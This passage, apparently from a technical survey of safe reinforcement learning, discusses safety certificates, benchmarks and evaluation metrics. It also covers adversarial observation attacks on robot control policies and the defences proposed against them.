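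The method also treats exploration as a constraint. The policy maximizes reward, but the uncertainty along its predicted path must reach a set minimum. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets that minimum, the constraint has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and exploration stops. On the pendulum, the method found a good policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

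The safety proof requires that at least one sampled model be close to the real system. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, a sufficient number of models is

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\phi\right)}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the real dynamics may differ from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness increases. With $n = 3$, $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives more than three million models even if $\phi$ is zero. The Gaussian process experiments used 30.

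Thirty seem to have been enough for these tasks. The main experiments drew a new model at every simulated step, which the theory does not cover. Neither this version nor the one that matches the theory had any violations. Their final returns were −185 and −190 respectively on the pendulum, and −275 for both on the cart-pole.

For larger problems, the researchers used five neural networks trained on recorded data. In five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, the agent stayed within budget throughout and earned more reward than SOOPER. It also stayed within budget on the race car over 75 episodes, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampling method come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so none of these comparisons is independent.

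### A safety certificate learned during exploration

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a random policy instead of a safe one. What grows with experience is a certificate, a barrier function $B(s)$ that is never negative. (Unlike the barriers used for projection, this one is high where the system is unsafe.) If $B$ is at most $\eta$ at the start, at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, then

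$$\Pr(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

The program fits $B$ to states labelled safe or unsafe. It then estimates how $B$ will change using a kernel method, which weights recorded steps by their similarity to the current one. When the agent is in an unsafe state, the program fits a linear model to 500 recent steps and replaces the action with the nearest one predicted to lead back to safety. It works as a recovery mechanism because it intervenes only after a violation.

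The next table compares the trained policies with the best-earning of four Lagrangian methods. Cost is the average per test episode:

| Task | Violations in training | Certified chance of safety | Kernel method: return, cost | Best-earning baseline: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 0.972 | 1,000, 0 | 1,000, 0 |
| Pendulum swing | 4,211 | 0.643 | −165, 7.8 | −120, 4.2 |
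| Mountain car | 342 | 0.572 | 93.0, 18.2 | 94.0, 12.8 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 0.958 | 3,204, 0 | 2,992, 0 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 0.915 | 3,820, 0 | 2,042, 21.2 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 0.729 | 5,820, 0 | 1,404, 50 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 0.872 | 5,483, 0 | 5,470, 0 |

The final policies did very well on the harder walking tasks, but the four-legged ant had about one violation for every six training steps. Majumdar and colleagues don't report training violations for the baselines, so the results don't show that exploration was safer than with those methods. In a separate test with the same limits, the hopper had 3,745 violations instead of 5,250, which suggests that the count varies a lot between runs.

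The certified probabilities also deserve caution. The bound requires a $c$ that holds in every state, but the published formula takes the minimum over states. With the paper's settings for the larger tasks, the allowance for estimation error is at least about $0.1\nu$ per step. In a state where $B$ is already at its lowest, no expected decrease can offset this allowance. If the estimate is accurate there, a valid $c$ must be at least about $0.1\nu$, so over 1,000 steps the bound on the probability would be at least about 100, far above 1.

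### When the confidence bounds are wrong

All these guarantees depend on how smooth the designer assumes the world to be. Suppose the rover's terrain is rougher than assumed, so that correlation falls off twice as fast with distance. After the first measurement, the correct lower bound at half a metre is −3.8, but the rover calculates 8.2 and enters. It calculates the chance of an excessive slope as about 1 in 11,000, when the true chance is about 1 in 16.

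More data can help the designer choose a better correlation, but they cannot prove that the ground is smooth, because a narrow crack between two measured spots would not appear in the measurements. The proofs rule out such surprises by assuming a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics, which for a real robot the engineer has to set by judgement.

Neural networks' uncertainty estimates may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match the actual errors. Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. If five networks predict stopping distances between 38 and 40 metres and the car needs 45, their disagreement is too small to indicate the danger. Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems do not carry over to the neural version of their method.

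Even if the five models were perfectly calibrated, some risk would remain. If the real system were statistically like another draw from the same distribution, its cost under a given policy would exceed all five predictions one time in six. With 30 models, it would exceed all the predictions one time in 31. A slightly lower budget adds protection, but optimizing the policy against those particular models reduces that protection.

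The experiments suggest that imperfect uncertainty estimates are still much better than none. As and colleagues trained an agent in one simulated environment and moved it to another with different motors and friction. Without the penalty for uncertainty, the agent sometimes exceeded its safety budget in the second environment. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. This broke their assumption about noise, but SOOPER still met its safety limits.

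### Safe regions on the far side of danger

Outward exploration can also miss the best behaviour. Suppose a motor runs safely at a gain of 1 or 3 but shakes itself apart at 2. A search that starts at 1 and certifies only nearby settings will never reach 3, however much data it collects. ActSafe's proof therefore compares its final policy only with policies it can reach through a chain of safe expansions. Vignola and colleagues likewise consider only policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies.

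The required safety margin can cut off a region of policies. If the budget is 25, a margin of 2 lowers the limit on expected cost to 23. The agent then can't reach a better policy if the only route to it passes through policies with an expected cost of 24. Better models and more samples permit a smaller margin, which can reopen the route.

SOOPER has been proven to converge to the best permitted policy overall, because a new policy doesn't have to resemble an old one if the prior policy can take over in time. This requires the prior to be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states that a cautious policy would not normally visit. For example, a prior trained only at low speed may fail to slow a fast car before a bend.

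The designer can also supply several safe starting policies. If a simulator or past records show that a gain of 3 is safe, the search can expand from there as well, without testing a gain of 2.

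## How safety and learning performance are compared

Wendl and colleagues judged SOOPER by its average cost per episode, Majumdar and colleagues counted violations during training, and Thananjeyan and colleagues ranked Recovery RL by successes per violation. The choice of measure can affect which method ranks highest.

### The measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
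| Final return | Average reward per episode of the finished policy | Everything that happened in training |
| Final cost | Average cost per episode of the finished policy | Training, and rare bad episodes |
| Total violations | Sum over all of training | How severe each one was |
| Cost rate | Total training cost divided by the number of steps | A burst of early accidents, if training is long |
| Budget overshoot | Average cost above the budget during training, as a share of the budget | All costs below the budget |
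| Intervention rate | Share of steps on which a safeguard changes the action | Whether the rejected actions were really dangerous |
| Successes per violation | Successes plus one, divided by violations plus one | How many there were of each |
| Reward efficiency | Area under the reward curve, relative to the best final reward | Harm done while learning |
| Computing time | Time to train, and time per decision | Time spent on tuning or on building a model |

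*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) recommends reporting cost rate alongside final return and final cost. Cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, not just in separate test episodes. If episodes last $T$ steps and the cost budget per episode is $d$, the average training episode is within budget when the cost rate is at most $d/T$. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.025.

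The definitions of overshoot and reward efficiency come from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*:

$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(C(t)-d,\,0\right)dt, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{R^\star(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}R(t)\,dt.$$

Here training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, and $C(t)$ and $R(t)$ are the average cost and reward per episode at time $t$. $R^\star$ is the best final reward any constrained method reached on the task. A method whose reward rises linearly from zero to $R^\star$ has an efficiency of 0.5.

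An invented example shows how the safer of two methods can depend on which episodes are counted. Both methods train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a budget of 25 per episode. The fast method has a cost of 100 per episode for the first 400 episodes and 10 per episode after that. The steady method has a cost of 20 in every episode.

| Invented numbers | Fast method | Steady method |
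|---|---|---|
| Final return | 20 | 16 |
| Final cost | 10 | 20 |
| Total training cost | 46,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| Overshoot | 1.2 | 0 |

The fast method's final policy is better on both measures, but it took more than twice as many unsafe steps to learn, which could rule the method out for learning on a physical robot.

If both methods train for another 3,000 episodes, the fast method's cost rate falls to 0.019, slightly below the steady method's, even though it had just as many early accidents. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the cost rate. Overshoot still differs between the two, at 0.3 for the fast method and 0 for the steady one, but it is the same for an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode as for one with no cost at all.

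Neither measure shows how the unsafe steps were spread out. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths with similar total costs, one with up to eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They argue that the second agent does less harm and learns more about where the boundary is. Their measure divides the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length and keeps the worst result from each batch. They report it separately for each third of training. The measure suits speeding or overheating, where duration matters, better than collisions, because ten separate crashes would score better than a single ten-step contact with a wall.

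The number of test episodes limits what can be concluded about a finished policy. If a policy completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so a hundred clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Yun and colleagues tested each quadrotor method far more thoroughly than that. They first used ten episodes to pick one saved version of the policy from each training run, which is sensible for deployment but can hide a decline later in the run.

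Test episodes also don't measure how safe an agent is during exploration. Narava and colleagues took all their reported results for CAPSULE from ten evaluation episodes after each update, so the violation counts exclude any violations that occurred while the agent gathered its training data.

### Gridworlds and Safety Gym

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small environments for eight safety problems, on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it does what the designers want. In four of the problems, this function differs from the reward. In the other four, which include safe exploration, the reward is correct and the difficulty is earning it without accidents. In the safe exploration environment, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water.

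Leike and colleagues present these environments as minimal checks, since an algorithm that is unsafe on a tiny grid is unlikely to be safe in harder environments. The island environment can also reveal excessive caution. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a DQN agent overestimated risk there after bad early experiences and settled on an overcautious policy, but it found the best policy when given extra information about how safe each state was.

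Ray and colleagues at OpenAI built Safety Gym, which moved the problem to simulated robots. Point turns and drives on a plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot's task can be to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box. The dangers include hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

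Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and tests whether the agent can do the task. Level 1 adds dangers and Level 2 adds more, so these two levels provide 18 environments with constraints. Any agent that exceeds the cost budget ranks below every agent within it. Of two agents within budget, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

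The first scores, which came from three seeds (training runs with different random numbers) and hand-tuned settings, are now mainly of historical interest. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of unconstrained PPO's return and exceeded the cost budget by 3% as much as PPO did. TRPO-Lagrangian, which is based on the same unconstrained method as CPO, earned 33%. CPO earned 78%, but with 59% of PPO's excess cost. On Doggo, the two Lagrangian methods earned 0% and 5%, so they were safe mostly because they achieved almost nothing. These results were a surprising defeat for CPO and made simple Lagrangian methods the standard baseline, though Ray and colleagues had left out the learned failure predictor from the original CPO experiments.

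### Newer suites

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on a maintained version of its physics engine. It added robots, robot hands, and speed-limit, camera-based and multi-agent tasks, as well as SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. The algorithms differed more in the navigation tasks, where layouts are random and costs fluctuated during training. *OmniSafe* (2023) is a separate software framework with modular versions of such algorithms and support for distributed computing.

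These suites score agents by average cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which targets hard constraints, uses Safety-Gymnasium tasks but also reports each method's probability of safety and flags any method below 50%.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare learning agents with the controllers engineers already use. The suite has only a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, but it supplies their equations of motion and constraints in symbolic form, so that a planner or a barrier filter can use them. It is therefore well suited to testing safeguards that need a model, whereas Safety Gym was built around learning from a cost signal. *safe-control-gym* can also inject repeatable disturbances into actions, measurements and physical properties.

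### What CRAX found

CRAX, released in June 2026, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks that it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times as high. It has eight tasks:

| Task | What earns reward | What has a cost | From Level 1 to Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reaching goals | Touching or entering hazards | 12 hazards become 20 |
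| Point Circle | Circling at a set radius | Leaving the arena, hazards | The arena shrinks and two hazards appear |
| Point Push | Pushing a block to a goal | Hazards | The goal starts to move |
| Humanoid Velocity | Moving forward | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit halves |
| Humanoid Height | Moving forward | Rising above a ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.3 to 1 metre |
| Spider Lift | Walking on six legs | Putting down a restricted foot | Two restricted feet become four |
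| Walker Pathway | Walking forward | Stepping into hazard zones | The largest gap between zones falls from 6 to 2 metres |
| Reacher Reach | Moving an arm to a target | Any part of the arm over a hazard | Four hazards become ten |

Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven safe methods on all 24 combinations of task and level, with ten seeds, 500 million steps per run and a budget of 25. A method won if it earned the most reward among those within budget:

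| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Share within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier by PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight while cost is over budget | 8 | 71% |
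| FOCOPS | Solves a constrained update related to CPO's | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 3 | 58% |

No method performed best in every case, but P3O and FOCOPS did so most often. PPOLag stayed within the safety limit most reliably, though its reward was often low.

The percentages exaggerate some of the differences. PPOPID exceeded the budget five times, but never by more than 1.5. On the first level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 but lost to PPOLag, which earned 34.3, because FOCOPS's average cost was 25.1 instead of 24.9. Plain PPO won twice only because the budget was too loose to matter in those two cases.

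Training curves show budget violations that final scores can miss. On Level 1, Tomilin and colleagues calculated reward efficiency and overshoot for four methods. P3O had the highest average efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID, but it also had the largest overshoot on nearly every task where the budget mattered. On Humanoid Velocity, its cost during training averaged more than twice the budget, although its final policy was well within the limit. Part of the overshoot may come from P3O's penalty weight, which starts at 0.01 and rises by 10% at a time, so it takes 49 increases to reach 1.

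Some violations come from the way a method adjusts its penalty and don't speed up learning. PPOPID overshot less than PPOLag on every task where either overshot, and learned only slightly more slowly on average. FOCOPS was the most efficient of the four methods on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, and overshot less than P3O on all three, though it barely learned on three of the walking tasks. Other violations seem harder to avoid, since every method clearly overshot on Point Push and Point Circle, where the agent has to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it.

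Tomilin and colleagues also tried two ways to help agents on Level 3. In the first, a curriculum, they divided the training steps equally among the three levels, starting with the easiest. In the second, transfer, they trained a network with plain PPO on Level 3 for half the steps, then continued training it with a safe method for the other half.

Neither the curriculum nor transfer helped on Point Goal. On Reacher Reach, the curriculum improved every method except PPOPID, while transfer left every method except FOCOPS over budget. Both helped on Walker Pathway, where agents trained directly had been too cautious to use much of their budget. On Humanoid Height, only the curriculum helped. Transfer also requires an agent to ignore danger for half its training, so it is an option only where violations are harmless.

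PPOLag lost much more reward when its budget was tightened from 25 to 15 than it gained when the budget was loosened to 35. Learning from camera images was harder. Even plain PPO learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the safe methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget.

### Why results from different papers are hard to combine

Methods often start with different amounts of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues compared PPO and SAC with a planner that had a model of the dynamics and corrected it with a Gaussian process. Although the model's parameters were badly overestimated, the planner performed as well before any learning as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data, which Yuan and colleagues attribute largely to the model. A learned barrier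 filter with the same model also needed far fewer examples to reduce violations than PPO with Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, but the two satisfied the constraints about equally well after training.

CAPSULE and Recovery RL both start with recorded data, which is another form of prior knowledge. A count of safety violations that begins when the agent starts learning leaves out any that occurred while the data was being recorded.

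Implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid speed-limit task. Their own earned 72% of PPO's reward but incurred 2.38 times the permitted cost. Another earned 71% and stayed within the cost limit, and the third was very safe but earned only 5%. The simulator can also affect how quickly an agent learns. Tomilin and colleagues matched a speed-limit task for a four-legged robot as closely as they could across CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. PPO-Lagrangian reached about the same reward in both, but it took 1 million steps in one and 1.9 million in the other.

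Tuning can also change the ranking. CRAX's main results use settings that suited locomotion without constraints. In a separate test on Point Push, lowering PPO's clipping limit, a setting unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then overtook FOCOPS, which had ranked first on that task in the main results, and the differences among the three almost disappeared. Tuning a new method while leaving the baselines at their defaults can easily produce a gain of this size.

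Three seeds are usually too few to detect such problems. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval for a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 and made the result look more certain than it was. By this standard, many of the small differences in the literature are probably noise, including some in the tuning test just described, which used three seeds.

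A budget above zero makes the scores harder to interpret. An agent that meets a budget of 25 may still spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard zone, and Safety Gym counts each step as 1 whether the robot is at the edge of the zone or in the middle. There is no obvious way to convert another paper's collision count to this scale.

Safety-Gymnasium, safe-control-gym and CRAX all run in simulation, and Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to real applications. The hardware tests of Recovery RL, SOOPER and AutoSafe are more realistic, but each used one machine and only a few training runs.

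### Comparing a shield with a Lagrangian method fairly

Suppose a researcher compares a shield with PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal. The shield needs a model of how the robot moves and where the hazards are, and PPO-Lagrangian doesn't. If only the shield gets the model, the experiment measures the benefit of the model as much as the benefit of shielding. The researcher should therefore also train a Lagrangian agent that uses the model, for example by practising in a simulator built from it. Comparing this agent with a Lagrangian agent trained without the model would show how much the model helps.

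Both methods also need the same safety requirement. A strict shield permits no unsafe steps, while a Lagrangian agent with a budget of 25 can take some to earn more reward. If the Lagrangian budget is set to zero, measured cost can never fall below it, so the usual update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. A better comparison uses a shield that allows a nonzero budget, such as ProSh, and tests both methods over a range of budgets.

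A comparison should use the same learning algorithm, network and number of tuning runs for every method. Tuning the shield has to include choosing the learning tuple, since the wrong one badly damages PPO's performance. Ray and colleagues add that methods which correct actions can be sensitive to how the designer scales those actions, so a benchmark's default scaling may put the shield at a disadvantage.

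The count of violations should start with the first recorded data and include pre-training. If the agent would have to learn on a physical robot, the count should also include violations from every tuning run. For example, if a Lagrangian method needs 20 trial runs to find good settings, the count should include the violations from all 20.

The test environment should differ from the shield's model in known ways. If the two are identical, finding zero violations only confirms what was already proved for the model. Reported computing time should include building the shield and checking each action as well as training, because a shield that takes longer than one control step to check an action can't protect the robot.

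## When the observations or the safety model are wrong

A safeguard judges a move using an observation of the state, a model of what the move will do and a definition of harm. An error in any of these can lead it to allow a harmful move. Suppose a sensor reads 9.2 when the robot near the drop is at 9.4. The projection filter then allows a move of 0.7 instead of 0.5, which carries the robot to 10.1 even without a push. Krasowski and colleagues rule out large observation errors by assuming the agent can observe the whole state with bounded precision.

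### Attacks that raise reward and cost together

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on agents trained to stay within a cost budget. The attacker changes each number in the observation by at most $\epsilon$, while the true state stays the same. One attack picks the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost, and another picks the one that leads to the action with the highest predicted reward.

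No policy within the cost budget can earn more reward than the best permitted policy, so an attack that pushes the reward above that level must also push the cost over the budget. An operator who watches only the reward would see an improvement and miss the violation.

The best permitted policy also uses its entire budget. For example, the best permitted mixture of the earlier policies A and B had an expected cost of 25, equal to the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever more rewarding unsafe policies exist, provided the agent can mix policies this way.

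The agents in their experiments had costs near zero before the attack, so they were probably vulnerable simply because they operated close to the point where costs begin. A car just below a speed limit incurs no cost, but slightly wrong observations can make it exceed the limit at every step.

The table shows the effect of the reward-raising attack on ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agents and on agents trained against that attack. Each pair of numbers is return, then cost:

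| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Trained against attack, no attack | Trained against attack, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 498, 0 | 552, 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0 | 359, 79 | 226, 0 | 242, 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 714, 121 | 596, 0 | 679, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 296, 89 | 275, 0 | 281, 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 122, 20 | 358, 0.5 | 364, 2.4 |
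| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 232, 81 | 123, 0.5 | 129, 3.0 |

The attack raised both reward and cost on four of the six tasks. On the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, reward dropped sharply, so an operator would have noticed. An older attack, which changes the agent's action as much as possible, reduced reward but often did little to raise cost, perhaps because it also kept the agent away from danger.

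In adversarial training, the agent learns from attacked observations, and $\epsilon$ grows gradually so that early attacks don't stop it from exploring. This nearly eliminated the extra cost on most tasks. It also reduced the return when there was no attack, by between 11% on Car-Run and 49% on Drone-Circle.

### How well the defences hold up

Liu and colleagues also bound the extra cost from one false observation. If a step costs at most 1, the bound is

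$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its input, and $p_s$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step. They conclude that a policy should keep its distance from danger, which would lower $p_s$. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the second term is 99, while $p_s$ is at most 1. The bound is a much better argument for policies that respond smoothly to their observations.

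Smooth policies did poorly in Liu and colleagues' own tests but better in a later one. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked the released policies at $\epsilon = 0.10$ without access to their networks. On Car-Circle, the average cost was 97 for the ordinary policy, about 66 for the two trained against attacks, and 0.8 for the best of three smooth policies. On Drone-Run, the two policies trained against attacks had higher costs (210 and 108) than the ordinary one (66). The best smooth policy had zero cost, but its return without an attack was 553 instead of 1,137.

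The strength of the attack may explain part of the reversal. Liu and colleagues trained and tested at $\epsilon = 0.05$ for cars and 0.025 for drones, so the later attack was two to four times as strong. The later test also used only one trained policy per defence and task. Even so, adversarial training is hard to rely on if it protects only against the attack strength the designer expected.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small physical robot by altering its processed camera and motion data. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 test drives, but in none of the five drives with random noise of the same maximum size. A robustness test that used only random noise would therefore have missed the problem.

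Attackers can also coordinate errors over time or across several agents. Most defences treat each false observation separately, but Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train against errors that build up from step to step. Their cost critic assumes the worst action that the attacker could provoke:

$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_c(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\Omega(s')$ contains every action the policy might choose if the attacker altered its observation of $s'$. Across four tasks, the method reduced cost under attack by a factor of up to 191, but a ratio can be this large simply because one of the costs is close to zero. Possibly because of a misprint, the published training target takes a minimum where this definition takes a maximum, which would give the best case instead of the worst.

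Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attacks on a few agents in a team could raise the safety cost while preserving the team's reward. Their upper bound on the added cost grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, though the actual cost may grow more slowly.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on the environment, rewards, actions and policies as well as on observations. A safeguard that checks an action offers no protection if an attacker changes the action afterwards.

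New attacks also keep appearing against defences that have worked only in experiments. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead calculates a minimum performance that holds for every attack up to a given strength. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher minimums. These certificates cover reward, so they would guarantee safety only if the reward reflected it.

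### Protecting every state the robot might be in

A safeguard can account for wrong observations by checking every state consistent with them. If a robot's sensor reads 9.2 and may be off by up to 0.2, the robot could be anywhere from 9.0 to 9.4. A filter that keeps the robot safe at every position in that range allows a move of at most 0.5, which is therefore safe at the true position.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, apply this to systems whose position estimate comes from a neural network. At each step, the filter works like this:

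1. A verification program calculates bounds on the network's output for every observation within $\epsilon$ of the one received.
2. The filter widens these bounds by the network's known error.
3. It allows the proposed action if Hamilton-Jacobi analysis shows that the action is safe from every state within the bounds.
4. Otherwise it chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

In a simulated test, an aircraft taxied along a runway using camera images. An attack on the images steered the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but the filter kept it on the runway. At one point the bounds included positions beyond the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a full right turn, which moved every possible position in a safe direction. In another test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to landmarks. An ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter treated the estimate as correct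 and failed to keep the vehicle safe, while the new filter kept it safe in all the sample runs.

The proof covers systems that have one control input or can be split into parts that each have one, and it requires a known limit on the attack. The range of states the system might be in must also be small enough that one direction of control is safe in all of them. A robot on a narrow bridge has no such direction if it doesn't know which edge it is near. Like the Hamilton-Jacobi method it uses, the filter is limited to systems with few state variables.

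### Training against physical disturbances

Disturbances can also push an agent that observes its state perfectly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) train agents to withstand them using the dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), which is based on SAC and has two policies and two adversaries. The safety policy aims to maximize the safety margin $h(s)$, while the safety adversary applies forces to shrink it. The safety critic, $Q_h$, estimates the smallest future margin. It is the worst-moment critic of Rao and colleagues with the disturbance as an extra input.

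The task policy maximizes reward against the second adversary, which tries to reduce it, and must keep $Q_h$ at or above zero against the safety adversary. A network sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. Where no action can guarantee safety, the multiplier rises to its maximum and the task policy concentrates on limiting the violation. DRAC aims for a robust final policy rather than safety during training, and it does not block any of the task policy's actions.

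Li and colleagues tested DRAC on a cart-pole, a race car and a walking robot, with five seeds each. SAC-Lagrangian and an earlier reachability method stayed safe without disturbances, but not under attack. Only DRAC and a version of it without the reward adversary stayed safe in every test, and DRAC earned considerably more reward than that version. Without disturbances, DRAC also earned more than SAC-Lagrangian and the reachability method.

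The comparison favours DRAC because it was tested against the same adversaries it had trained against. The version without the reward adversary gives better evidence of general robustness, since it also stayed safe against an adversary it had not trained against. All the forces were within the limits used in training. On the cart-pole, the adversary could push at most half as hard as the agent.

Other methods use similar training to build a safeguard. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes one by Hsu and colleagues that trains a backup controller against an adversary. Before the task policy acts, the method checks that a tracking controller could keep the system safe for a fixed time after the action under any allowed disturbance.

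### When the model leaves something out

All the hard guarantees require a conformant model, which means that the real next state must always lie in $F(s,a)$, the set of next states the model allows. Krasowski and colleagues explain that this set must cover both randomness in the environment and the designer's uncertainty about it. For the robot near the drop, the model "the next position is $x + a$, give or take 0.1" is conformant if no push ever exceeds 0.1.

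With a push of 0.15, the projected move of 0.5 takes the robot to 10.05, over the edge. The same push at position 5 does no harm. The proof covers neither case, because the disturbance exceeds the assumed limit. Testing can show that a model is not conformant by finding a single real outcome outside $F(s,a)$, but no number of outcomes inside it rules out a larger push later.

A fixed limit on disturbances can also misdescribe the error. If a worn motor produces only half of each commanded move, the error is 0.5 for a move of 1 and zero when the robot stands still. A fixed allowance of 0.5 would cover the motor but also restrict the robot when it isn't moving. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that such limits could describe only some of its examples. It instead builds shields from controllers that people have proved safe with theorem-proving software.

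Probabilistic models have a similar weakness. Suppose a robot has slipped in 2 of 100 moves. The estimated risk is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 7%. A shield with a 5% limit that relied on the estimate would allow the move, although the true risk may be above the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shields built from single estimates lose their guarantee. Its shield, like the robust shield of Brorholt and colleagues, uses ranges learned from data. The paper proves that this shield keeps the agent safe with high confidence both during and after learning. As the data improve, the ranges narrow and the shield blocks fewer safe actions.

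### Safeguards that check their own model

A robot can measure how far its actual motion differs from the prediction, which lets a safeguard detect some model errors while it runs. Fisac and colleagues, in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), tested this on real quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a 2.8-metre ceiling. A Hamilton-Jacobi filter assumed a range $W(s)$ of disturbances in each state. A Gaussian process then estimated the real disturbance $w(s)$ from flight data. The safe controller took over if the aircraft reached the edge of the safe set, or if

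$$\Pr\left(w(s) \in W(s) \mid \text{data}\right) \le \lambda_0.$$

Suppose the filter allows for disturbances of up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction. If the disturbance is currently estimated at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that it is within those limits is about 98%. If wind raises the estimate to 1.8, the probability falls to about 66%, which would trigger the safe controller if the threshold were 80%.

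In one experiment, a fan blew at the quadrotor from the floor, a disturbance the model didn't include. With the check active, the aircraft moved away from the disturbed area and stayed safe, whereas it could become unsafe without the check. In another experiment, the quadrotor computed a new disturbance range from only ten seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. The check detected that the measurements were close to the edge of the range and kept the aircraft away from the ground until a better model was ready.

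This is good evidence that online checks can catch real modelling errors, but the check used in flight guarantees the model's reliability only at the current state, not along the whole path ahead. The check also made the aircraft cautious. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) notes that, in strong wind, the earlier system shrank its safe set instead of recomputing it, which was fast but overly conservative.

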